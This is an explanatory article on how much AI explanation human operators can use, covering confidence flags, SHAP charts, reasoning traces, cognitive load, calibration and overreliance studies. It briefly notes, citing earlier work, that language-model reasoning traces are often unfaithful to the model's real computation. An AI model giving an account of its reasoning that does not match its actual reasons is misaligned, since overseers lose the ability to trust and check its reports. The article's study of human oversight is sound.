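# How much AI explanation human operators can use: confidence flags, SHAP plots and reasoning traces

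## What operators are shown and what cognitive load is

Many organisations let an AI system score, sort or decide cases and have a person check the results. An operator is anyone who checks, accepts or overrides an AI system's outputs as part of a task, such as a fraud analyst, a radiologist or a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions. Explanation depth is the amount of justification the software gives the operator for an output, from a one-word warning to pages of reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI, the field concerned with making model outputs understandable to people, study which depths help operators and which hinder them.

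Suppose a bank's fraud model holds a card payment of €1,840 to an electronics shop, and an analyst has to release it or block it. The shallowest explanation the screen could show is "87% likely fraud". This is a confidence flag, a short signal of how likely the output is to be right, which can also be a colour or a word. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are right, about 87 of every 100 payments with this score are fraudulent and 13 are genuine. The flag doesn't help the analyst tell which payments are the genuine ones.

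A bar chart gives more detail by showing which inputs moved the score: a delivery address the customer has never used raised it a lot, the hour (2 a.m.) raised it a little, and nine years of clean account history lowered it. An analyst who knows that the customer moved house last month now has a reason to doubt the score. This type of chart shows a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides a prediction among its inputs. The SHAP method, for example, calculates these numbers using Shapley values from cooperative game theory.

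The most detailed explanation an analyst gets is a reasoning trace, a page of text in which a language model goes through the account file and writes out its steps before recommending a block: the address is new, nothing on file explains it, and the goods are easy to resell. The analyst can check the second claim by looking for a change-of-address form in the file. But the trace takes minutes to read, and two hundred more payments may be waiting. It also may not show the model's real reasons. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite earlier work that found traces are often unfaithful to the computation behind them.

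Some designs put all three depths of explanation in one display. The machine-shop system in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) estimates how worn a cutting tool is and gives the machinist confidence values, a review flag, attributions and a report from a language model. On a badly worn tool, its confidence was 0.95 and it raised no flag. On a borderline tool, confidence was 0.55, below the threshold of 0.85, and the report recommended that the machinist check by hand. On another machining setup, the prediction was wrong, but confidence was 0.68, low enough to trigger the flag. These three selected samples illustrate the design but don't show how machinists would use it.

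### The proposal and its three claims

Because explanations take time to read, a common design proposal is to match their depth to the operator's workload. Operators with many cases get brief flags, those with some time get attributions, and full reasoning is shown when cases are few or serious.

Conklin and colleagues recently proposed an engine for a sailor who watches a submarine's cyber-defence display alongside combat duties. The engine estimates the risk attached to each reasoning trace. It separately estimates how much capacity the crew has left from data the boat already records, such as its depth, its recent manoeuvres and the number of vessels it is tracking (more than 15 counts as high load). It then either handles the alert itself and logs it, shows the sailor only the riskiest step, asks for an audit of the full trace or, when communications allow, passes the case to a team on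 shore.

For emergency response, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose explanations of two to three seconds when load is high, such as a spoken "Clear path detected. High certainty," and longer, layered ones when it drops. The framework's stated goal is to raise trust and lower load over time. Fernando and colleagues also write of calibrating trust, but an operator could trust the system more and feel less burdened while accepting more of its errors. The framework is conceptual, and they leave testing for future work. Conklin and colleagues likewise only hypothesize their central claim, that data about the boat's surroundings predict how well people review.

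The proposal combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

More detailed explanations can take more effort to use, but a bare flag can send the analyst to search the account file by hand, and a good chart might save that search. Reasoning traces seem more likely to add effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that watching an agent's reasoning and actions in real time can catch mistakes early, but often demands more than users can keep up with.

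*More detailed explanations help people find errors, up to a point.* An example in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) shows why they might. The method breaks down an AI agent's confidence in a task into separate claims, each with its evidence. In one run the overall score was 0.08, low enough that most people would discard the work. The breakdown traced this to one claim, compliance with policy, which scored 0.10 while two others scored 0.95 and 0.93. The agent had later corrected the offending value, but the graph did not include the correction. Because the breakdown identifies the weak claim, a user can check that step and overrule the overall score, which they could not do from the 0.08 alone.

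The reader's capacity limits this benefit. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off and reports repeated warnings that review decays into sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. It recommends giving reviewers evidence, uncertainty information and citations, which also gives them more to read. Extra material may help up to some point and add to the overload beyond it, but theory alone can't establish where that point is.

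*The best depth falls as volume rises.* This claim does not follow from the other two, because a manager with a growing queue can either shorten every explanation or have operators study fewer cases properly. The submarine engine does some of both. It also shows that "short when busy, full when grave" can require short and full explanations at the same time, because the sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where a real intrusion does the most damage. Conklin and colleagues respond by estimating exposure to attack separately from load, so that a busy crew loses only the low-value alerts.

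### Working memory and cognitive load

The case for short explanations draws on research into working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven" made its limits famous. People can usually repeat a list of about seven words or digits without error. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, suggests that the article's most important contribution may instead have been the idea of the chunk, a group of items that a person already knows as a single unit. The string FBICIAUSA has nine letters, but a reader who knows the American abbreviations holds it as three chunks. Miller later told Cowan that the economist Herbert Simon used to say Miller had the right idea but the wrong number.

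Cowan's earlier review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the limit at three to five chunks and treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Silent repetition explains part of the gap between the two figures. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan prevented people from rehearsing the items; the participants recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list. Psychologists still dispute what the limit consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views. Some psychologists believe memory has a fixed number of slots and that whatever does not fit is forgotten. Others believe all items share one resource, so each added item blurs the rest. An analyst halfway down a long trace has therefore either forgotten the address from the opening lines or remembers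 it only vaguely.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. John Sweller developed the theory in the 1980s to guide teaching. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person already knows, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Both depend on how many related elements a person must hold in mind at once.

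Length is therefore a poor guide to cognitive load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) compares learning fifty French words with writing a few French sentences. The learner can study each of the fifty words separately. The sentences contain fewer elements, but these interact, because changing a noun alters the article and perhaps the verb.

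In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) applies the distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load to reasoning traces. Schröppel argues that continuous text makes the reader keep track of facts, inferences and interim conclusions all at once, and that much of this burden would go away if each step contained what the reader needs to verify it. In the fraud case, comparing the delivery address with the change-of-address form is intrinsic load, while scrolling back to find out which of two addresses a sentence means is extraneous. A designer can make the trace easier to check by clarifying that sentence, but deleting the address to save space would remove information the analyst needs for the check.

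Cognitive load depends on expertise. Experienced people hold as one chunk what a beginner has to assemble from parts. Sweller and colleagues describe an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps novices becomes useless and then harmful as their knowledge grows. For example, a chart that a new analyst needs may only slow down a colleague with ten years in the job.

Designers have two reasons to be cautious when applying this theory. First, its experiments mostly measure what students learn, whereas an analyst needs to reach a correct decision and doesn't have to remember the case afterwards. Sweller and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not try to compare load directly and counted better learning as support for the theory. Second, Conklin and colleagues write that exceeding the limits of working memory makes processing collapse rather than slow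 down. This looks too strong for text on a screen, because a reader who gets lost can go back, though that takes time. Listeners have to remember a spoken explanation because it is gone after a few seconds.

### How researchers measure load

The usual measure of cognitive load is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from NASA's Ames Research Center. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings from 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. In the full procedure, the overall score is an average of the six ratings, weighted by how much each person thinks each scale contributed to the workload. Studies that skip the weighting report a "raw TLX". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version yields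 more insight for a reasonable amount of extra work.

Ratings are easy to collect and, according to Sweller and colleagues, sensitive to small differences in effort. But one overall rating combines intrinsic and extraneous load, so a designer cannot tell from a high score whether the case was hard or the page was badly laid out. People also report more load in a single rating at the end than they do on average when they rate each task as they go, so scores from studies that collect ratings at different points are hard to compare.

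Researchers have other measures, all imperfect. They can time the task, but a slow analyst may be careful or confused. They can ask questions about the content afterwards to find out what people took in. In a secondary-task test, the person also responds to something simple, such as a tone. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare, though the tone itself takes some attention. Conklin and colleagues report that physiological measures can exceed 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but these require body-worn sensors and eye trackers.

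Studies of explanations have rarely measured overload, even though the field is very concerned with it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and listed only five under workload.

Effort ratings also don't measure performance. Even the performance scale in NASA-TLX records how well people believe they did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested four displays for approving actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which were unsafe. A different group of 20 people used each display. The conventional display had the lowest raw TLX score, 27.3, but also the lowest accuracy, 68.3%. A chronological log scored 44.3 on raw TLX, with 77.5% accuracy. A display built around the consequences of the action was rated about as demanding as the log, at 43.0, and reached 80.8% accuracy, although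 the study could not rule out that it and the log perform equally well.

### Overreliance and its opposite

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. In the fraud case, an analyst overrelies by blocking the genuine payment because the screen shows 87%, and underrelies by releasing a stolen-card payment because the model raises so many false alarms. The table sorts the decisions from the approval study this way, treating a harmless proposal as a right output and an unsafe one as wrong. Each display accounts for 240 decisions.

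| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance: 110 with the conventional display, 105 with the log | Underreliance: 10 with the conventional display, 15 with the log |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance: 66 with the conventional display, 39 with the log | Correct rejection: 54 with the conventional display, 81 with the log |

Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI, which Rong and colleagues list as a measure of trust. Agreement counts all acceptances, whether the action was unsafe or harmless, and here it falls from 176 to 144. By itself, that drop could mean better judgement or blanket suspicion. Counting unsafe and harmless actions separately resolves the ambiguity. With the log, people accepted 27 fewer unsafe actions and rejected five more harmless ones. Their median time per decision rose from 16.3 to 38.6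 seconds.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common errors are. Half the proposals in the study were unsafe, a rate few workplaces would tolerate. At the same rates of stopping and blocking, operators shown the log would stop about two more unsafe actions in a queue of 1,000 proposals with ten unsafe ones, and would block about 41 more harmless ones. The figure of 41 is uncertain because it rests on a difference of five decisions in the study, but a display that looks clearly better when errors are frequent can still cause too many needless blocks when they are rare.

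## Theory: reading time, queues and the cost of checking

Every explanation takes up part of an operator's shift. In an invented example, an operator has 420 minutes to decide 600 cases, and each case takes 15 seconds to look at and decide without an explanation. A confidence flag adds 3 seconds, a SHAP chart adds 20, and a 900-word reasoning trace adds 225 at a reading speed of 240 words a minute. That speed is close to the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction, which *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimated at 238 words a minute from 190 studies.

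Traces for every case would take 2,250 minutes, more than five full shifts, while flags take 30 minutes. After the flags and the basic decisions, the operator has 240 minutes left, enough for charts on the 120 cases with the lowest confidence and traces for 53 of them.

| Work | Cases | Seconds per case | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic decision | 600 | 15 | 150 |
| Flag | 600 | 3 | 30 |
| SHAP chart | 120 | 20 | 40 |
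| Reasoning trace | 53 | 225 | 199 |
| Total | | | 419 |

Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to the website Education Progress, so a slow reader would finish 38 traces in the same time and a fast reader 66. If the operator also spends a minute comparing each trace with the case file, the earlier figure of 53 traces falls to 42.

The operator could instead spend 200 of the 240 minutes reading charts for all 600 cases, which would leave time for ten traces. Alternatively, the full 240 minutes would be enough to read a written explanation of up to 96 words for every case.

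Suppose 30 of the 600 outputs are wrong, and 18 of these are among the 120 cases flagged as low-confidence. The flag is useful, because a random fifth of the cases would contain only about six errors. But deeper reading of the flagged cases can catch at most 18 errors, however good the charts and traces are. The other 12 are among the 480 unflagged cases, which get only the 15-second look. If the errors are spread evenly over the flagged cases, reading the 53 traces can catch at most about eight errors.

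The ceiling of 18 would rise with a better flag but not with a better trace. The operator could also read traces from randomly chosen unflagged cases. Ten of these a day would include a wrong output about once every four days, while the ten flagged cases they replace would have included one or two every day. This is a bad trade if the only aim is to catch errors, but after some months it would give the organisation an estimate of how many errors the flag misses.

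### Why a few seconds matter in a queue

In the shift example all 600 cases are there in the morning. In many jobs they arrive through the day, and then a longer explanation for one case also delays the cases behind it. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one operator who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one needs varies randomly around an average. The mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

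mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases the operator can finish in an hour and arrivals is the number that come in. With 50 arrivals an hour and 60 seconds per case, capacity is 60 and the mean time is a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes. Now add an explanation that takes nine seconds to read. Capacity falls to about 52 and the mean time rises to half an hour (slightly under 28 minutes without the rounding). The work on each case has grown by 15%, and the delay has grown almost fivefold. With twelve added seconds, capacity equals arrivals and the backlog grows without limit.

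The same nine seconds add little delay when the queue is short. With 30 arrivals an hour, they raise the mean time from 2 minutes to 2.7. The delay from extra reading depends on how much slack the operator has, and this is the best theoretical support for the claim that explanations should get shorter as volume rises.

The formula leaves out variation in reading time and changes in the operator's pace, both of which matter for the proposal. It gives the same wait for a nine-second note on every case as for a 225-second trace on one case in 25. But a long trace delays every case behind it, so rationing long traces produces somewhat longer waits than the formula gives. When the queue grows, operators can also skim the traces or stop opening them. The queue then stays short, and the extra detail leads to missed errors instead of longer waits.

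### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, whereas researchers often blame it on cognitive bias or misplaced trust. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or do the task alone. Each option has drawbacks, such as time and mental effort, and benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. People lean towards the option with the best balance, often without deliberating. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much quicker or easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

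In the invented shift, 5% of the outputs are wrong, so an operator who picks cases at random reads 20 traces, or 75 minutes of text, for each wrong output. The reading time falls to 25 minutes among flagged cases, where 15% are wrong, and rises to 150 minutes among unflagged ones. An operator whose manager counts closed cases therefore has little reason to read the traces for unflagged cases.

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference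 to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way unaided takes much longer.

In the second experiment, people read the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). This was the same information as the highlighted path, but they had to trace it through the maze step by step. In the medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers with the written path than with the highlighted one. Across all the mazes, they did no better with the written path than with no explanation. In an exploratory follow-up, the part of the path beyond a wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people.

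Rewards mattered as well. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

An account like this can be hard to refute, since a researcher can always say after a failed experiment that checking must have taken too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, found none, and then suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. Their last experiment helps because it separately measured how much people valued explanations. People could earn 100 credits working with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits and get an explanation too. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation, which matches the results on overreliance. They also gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, which matches less well because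 the path had not reduced overreliance in either.

The maze task was also an unusually favorable case, because a path either crossed a wall or didn't, the stakes were low, and the explanations always exposed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP gives people only a rough idea of what drives an output and doesn't necessarily show whether the output is right.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

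Fok and Weld (2023) make that last point the centre of their theory in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Improvement here means complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Mazes are also their model case. Finding a way through a large maze can take a long search, while checking a proposed path takes only as long as following it. Some problems in computer science have the same asymmetry. Even in a maze the check can be one-sided, because finding that a proposed path crosses a wall doesn't show that no legal path exists.

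A reader can check an AI's answer from highlighted text alone only if that text is enough to show whether the answer is right. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted source, the reader only has to read that sentence. But an AI might also classify a film review as positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. This shows the reader what influenced the AI, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

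Most feature attributions resemble the second example. In the fraud case, the chart shows the analyst that a new address raised the score, but a phone call would be a better way to find out whether the customer made the payment. Attributions can sometimes expose a blunder, as when a lung-cancer model bases its diagnosis on an artefact outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason, and an operator who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer or have to solve the case from scratch.

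Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. By their classification, the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of these, and none of the 24 showed a clear complementary gain. (In three of them, people and AI together beat either alone, but they also did so without the explanation.) The explanation did allow verification in the other five, and all five showed a gain. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the outcomes were already known, so the list shows that the theory fits past results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

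Verifying the AI's answer also has limited benefit if the operator can't solve the case alone. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who can solve 80% of the tasks alone reaches 82% with the AI's help (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%). Someone who can solve half of them reaches only 55%, even though neither person ever overrelies on the AI.

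Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A post-hoc explanation, generated after the answer, is good enough if the operator can use it to settle the case. Doubts about the faithfulness of reasoning traces are therefore less serious for operators than for engineers debugging the model. For example, an analyst can confirm that a change-of-address form exists whether or not the model used it to reach its decision.

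The usual definition of overreliance can also be unfair, since it judges each decision by an outcome nobody could have known. If the fraud score is a well-calibrated 87% and the analyst has nothing else to go on, blocking such payments may be a sensible policy. Yet about 13 of every 100 blocks would count as overreliance because the payments turn out to be legitimate. Fok and Weld would instead judge the policy by whether the operator relies on the AI when it is likely to do better than the operator would. That is fairer, but researchers then have to estimate how well the operator and the AI would each have done.

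### When a longer explanation saves time

An operator has to read an explanation and then check whether the output is right, so both accounts imply that a longer explanation can reduce the total effort if it makes checking easier. The time and effort spent checking is the verification cost. Fok and Weld imagine an operator who has to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. If the AI names one exit and draws the path to it, the operator still has to work out the routes to the other two. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the operator can compare them directly. Fok and Weld conjecture, but did not test, that only the second explanation would produce a complementary gain. Even with that explanation, the operator would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit.

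The fraud queue offers a similar comparison, again with invented numbers. A flag takes 3 seconds to read, but an analyst who doubts it may then search the account file for four minutes. A 100-word explanation that gives the date of the address change and links to the form takes 25 seconds to read and perhaps 20 to confirm, which saves that analyst more than three minutes. The shift budget left out this saving because it counted only the seconds an explanation adds. An analyst who would have accepted the flag without searching takes 42 seconds longer with the explanation, though it may prevent an error.

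Reading time can also fall from one case to the next. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) note that explaining each case separately gives the reader a different set of numbers every time. They propose one base set of numbers for typical cases, with only the differences shown for unusual ones. In their house-price example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price, and in larger houses it adds a further $51,000. A reader who remembers the first figure only has to learn the second. However, such an explanation follows the model's predictions less closely than one fitted to each case.

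### Redundant detail and expert readers

Cognitive load theory also predicts which details are worth operators' reading time. In *The Redundancy Principle in Multimedia Learning*, Sweller (2012) calls information redundant when people get it in several forms or with unnecessary elaboration. Coordinating it with the essential material takes up working memory and interferes with learning. In *When redundant on-screen text in multimedia technical instruction can interfere with learning* (2004), a group of 25 technical apprentices received the same text in writing and in speech at once. The experiments compared this with presenting the two at different times or leaving one out, and produced evidence against the common assumption that two forms are better than one. However, some later experiments failed to reproduce the redundancy effect, and a few found the opposite.

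An analyst's screen might show the new delivery address in the chart, the trace and a summary above the trace. According to the theory, reading it the second and third times takes effort and adds nothing. The analyst might also mistake three statements of one fact for three separate reasons. Repetition from an independent source can be useful. An analyst who reads in the trace that there is no change-of-address form, and then finds none in the file, has verified that claim.

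Whether a detail is redundant also depends on the reader, and the theory uses this to explain the expertise reversal effect. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews the experiments that led researchers to identify it in teaching. A later experiment, described in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, used extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when the extracts came with line-by-line notes in modern English. Shakespeare experts learned more without the notes, and those who had them reported a higher load because they could not avoid comparing the notes with their own interpretation.

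Comparing an explanation with what they already know distracts students, but it is part of an operator's job. An experienced analyst who keeps testing a trace against her own view of the case will find it tiring, but her employer wants her to do that checking. It is therefore plausible that detail slows and tires experts, but much less certain that it reduces the number of errors they find.

Even in teaching, extra guidance doesn't always hurt experts. The article from the Chartered College of Teaching notes that the effect may not fully reverse when novices and experts are close in knowledge. It also uses "expertise" narrowly, to mean knowledge of a particular kind of task. An analyst can be an expert on stolen cards but a beginner with a type of fraud that appeared last week. This suggests matching the amount of detail to the operator's experience with that kind of case, whereas the submarine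 and emergency-response proposals match it to workload. Teachers have tried something similar. In a psychology course, prompts helped students write learning journals at first but made no difference to results in the second half of the semester, when the students who still had them put in less effort. Students did better when the prompts were phased out in step with their own progress than when they stayed.

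### Explanations also persuade

These theories treat an explanation as information that takes time and effort to use, but an explanation can also make people believe the AI. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust in both correct and incorrect recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", not telling participants how accurate the AI was, and giving no feedback during the main task. Their results therefore concern the effort of checking when trust stays roughly constant. At work, a longer explanation may change both the effort of checking and people's trust in the AI.

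In the cost-benefit account, persuasion lowers the benefit that people expect from checking. The operator in the shift example spends 25 minutes reading traces for each wrong output among the flagged cases. Suppose fluent explanations convince the operator that only 5% of these cases are wrong, when the true figure is 15%. The operator would then expect to read for 75 minutes per error, so skipping the traces would seem reasonable even though checking is no harder than before. In a related result, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found that the reasoning formats people preferred were associated with high trust and low willingness to verify.

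Fok and Weld point out that when an AI is more accurate than the operator, an explanation that simply persuades operators to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy. The same explanation can lower their accuracy if the AI is the less accurate of the two. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that operators checked the AI's answers, unless the results also show what they did when the AI was wrong.

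## Experiments on confidence flags

A confidence flag starts as a number attached to an output. Many prediction models already calculate one. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, and the share of trees that agree gives a rough probability. Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence in its report. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, asked 16 AI systems for a percentage with every audit of a patient record, and got one in all but eight of 12,000 runs. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different percentages, while GPT-5.4-mini used 36.

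The developer then checks calibration on outputs whose right answers are known. Suppose 200 outputs average 90% confidence but 85% of them are right, and another 300 average 60% confidence but 70% are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, which average 8 points when weighted by the number of outputs. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The developer can fit a correction that turns a raw 90% into 85% and a raw 60% into 70%, but this doesn't always work. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tried several standard corrections on a loan-approval model. The average gap was 5.8 points before correction and 6.2 to 7.7 points afterwards, so they kept the uncorrected model.

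Finally, the developer chooses a threshold. If it is 85%, the software might accept outputs with confidence above 85% or show them in green, and ask the operator to check the rest. A lower threshold saves the operator work but lets more errors through.

### Calibration doesn't locate the errors

If a perfectly calibrated model marks 100 outputs 90% sure, ten of them are wrong, and an operator has to check all 100 to be certain of finding every error. A second model might also get 90 of 100 outputs right, but mark 80 of them 95% sure and the other 20 only 70% sure. If four of the 80 and six of the 20 are wrong, this model is perfectly calibrated too. But an operator who checks its 20 least confident outputs will find six of the ten errors, whereas checking 20 random outputs from the first model would find about two.

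Discrimination is the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 50%, which is chance level, and the second about 72%. Correcting the calibration usually doesn't change this score, because the usual corrections change the confidence numbers but keep the outputs in the same order, with the same 20 at the bottom.

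AI agents seem to be improving on calibration faster than on discrimination. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the research in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, while discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. The confidence percentage on a newer agent's output may therefore be more accurate on average without helping an operator find the errors.

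### How people respond to high and low confidence

An early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with an AI's help. According to Cau and Spano's summary, showing the AI's confidence calibrated people's trust, in that they followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that it made their decisions more accurate. Both results can hold because a person who doubts the AI's answers at 60% confidence does better only if they get more than 60% of those cases right, and cases that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

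For the loan-approval study, Cau and Spano recruited 288 people online, most of whom knew little about lending. Each participant decided eight practice loans, learning the right answer after each. They then decided eight main loans without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct decision on these. One group worked without AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence as a percentage and its 83% accuracy on test data, and four of them also got an explanation. The table shows average results for the main loans.

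| AI's confidence | AI's prediction | Loans | Participants who agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (68–85%) | Right | 2 | 88% |
| High (68–85%) | Wrong | 2 | 79% |
| Low (9–43%) | Right | 3 | 57% |
| Low (9–43%) | Wrong | 1 | 72% |

In Cau and Spano's loan study, high confidence multiplied the odds that participants agreed with the AI by about 3.4. Confidence was a bad guide in this study because Cau and Spano had deliberately included extra errors to see whether people would overrely on the AI. The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. A participant who followed every confident prediction and reversed every unconfident one would have got three of the eight loans right, compared with five for one who always followed the AI. Participants averaged just over four.

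The study therefore tests a miscalibrated flag on a small scale, although Cau and Spano did not design it to. The practice loans had the same overall error rate, so participants had some chance to notice that the AI was less reliable than its stated 83%. They still accepted most of its confident errors. They also overruled correct low-confidence predictions more often (43%) than the wrong one (28%), although the 28% comes from a single loan.

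Part of the trouble may have been that the displayed confidence did not mean what it appeared to mean. Cau and Spano calculated it from entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, so it was not the chance that the prediction was right. With only two possible answers, a prediction that has a 30% chance of being right should be reversed. A participant who took "30%" literally therefore had a good reason to overrule the AI, but this would have been a mistake on three of the four low-confidence loans.

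The study can't show how much of the agreement the flag caused. The high and low flags were on different loans, and no loan was shown with more than one confidence number. Applications on which the model's confidence is high may also be easy for people to judge, so participants might have agreed with many of those predictions without the flag. Everyone who saw the AI's advice also saw its confidence, so the study compares high flags with low flags but doesn't compare advice with and without a flag.

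### Adding explanations to the flag

Each of the four explanation groups saw a different type of explanation: similar past applications, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals, which list changes to the application that would reverse the prediction. Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to give the highest accuracy, but it did not clearly do so. Counterfactuals came closest to a reliable benefit, although participants found them harder to understand than the SHAP chart. However, the groups did not clearly differ when compared directly.

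Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. The two halves did not differ clearly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the loans. Both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI information (its prediction, confidence and accuracy). When Cau and Spano split the rankings by confidence level instead, the AI information ranked level with or above the explanation, so the rankings are weak evidence of what people used.

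*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from 146 people in the loan study with data from 96 who had screened job applicants in another experiment, so it is not independent confirmation of the loan study. It tested whether an explanation of the single case, such as a SHAP chart, works better than a summary of how the model behaves in general. On the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and a case-specific explanation multiplied them by about 1.5. The regression implies that together they raised accuracy from roughly 49% to 81%. But the correct choice in all of these decisions was to agree with the AI, so a display that made people agree blindly would have produced the same improvement.

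Only 133 decisions involved a wrong prediction with low confidence. In these, the case-specific explanation reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may use the details to rationalize the AI's answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and the statistical result is borderline (p = 0.041). The paper reports that overreliance in the low-need group fell from 28% to 11%, while its regression implies a fall from about 81% to 62% for the job applications. Both show a fall, but a designer would need firmer numbers before tailoring explanations to personality.

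In a third experiment, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six decision aids in meal planning for people with diabetes: a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a prompt to enter their own confidence, reflective questions from the AI, and a chart of past performance. The 108 participants, 18 for each aid, answered each of 20 questions first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with their aid.

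Accuracy rose in the confidence group (p = 0.004), while its average trust rating barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.0. This is a better result for flags than the one from 2020, but the display also showed participants their own confidence. Someone who is 50% sure and sees that the AI is 95% sure has a reason to switch that the AI's number alone wouldn't give. The accuracy tests were also run on each group separately, so they don't show that confidence levels improved accuracy more than the other five aids did.

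Across all six groups, when the AI was wrong, participants changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46%) to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 initial mistakes.

### The cost of a flag

Confidence flags seem easy to read. Chen and colleagues calculated an information load for each aid, and confidence levels tied for the lowest at 0.60, compared with 1.52 for text explanations and 1.97 for the AI's questions. However, these scores don't measure how long people took. In the loan study, participants rated high-confidence loans about 0.4 points easier than low-confidence ones on a seven-point scale. A low-confidence flag may take no longer to read than a high-confidence one, but it leaves the operator with more thinking to do.

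Words and colours could be quicker to read than percentages, but they contain less information. If the screen shows everything above 85% in green, an 86% output looks the same as a 99% one. The loan study tested only percentages, so its results may not apply to coarser flags.

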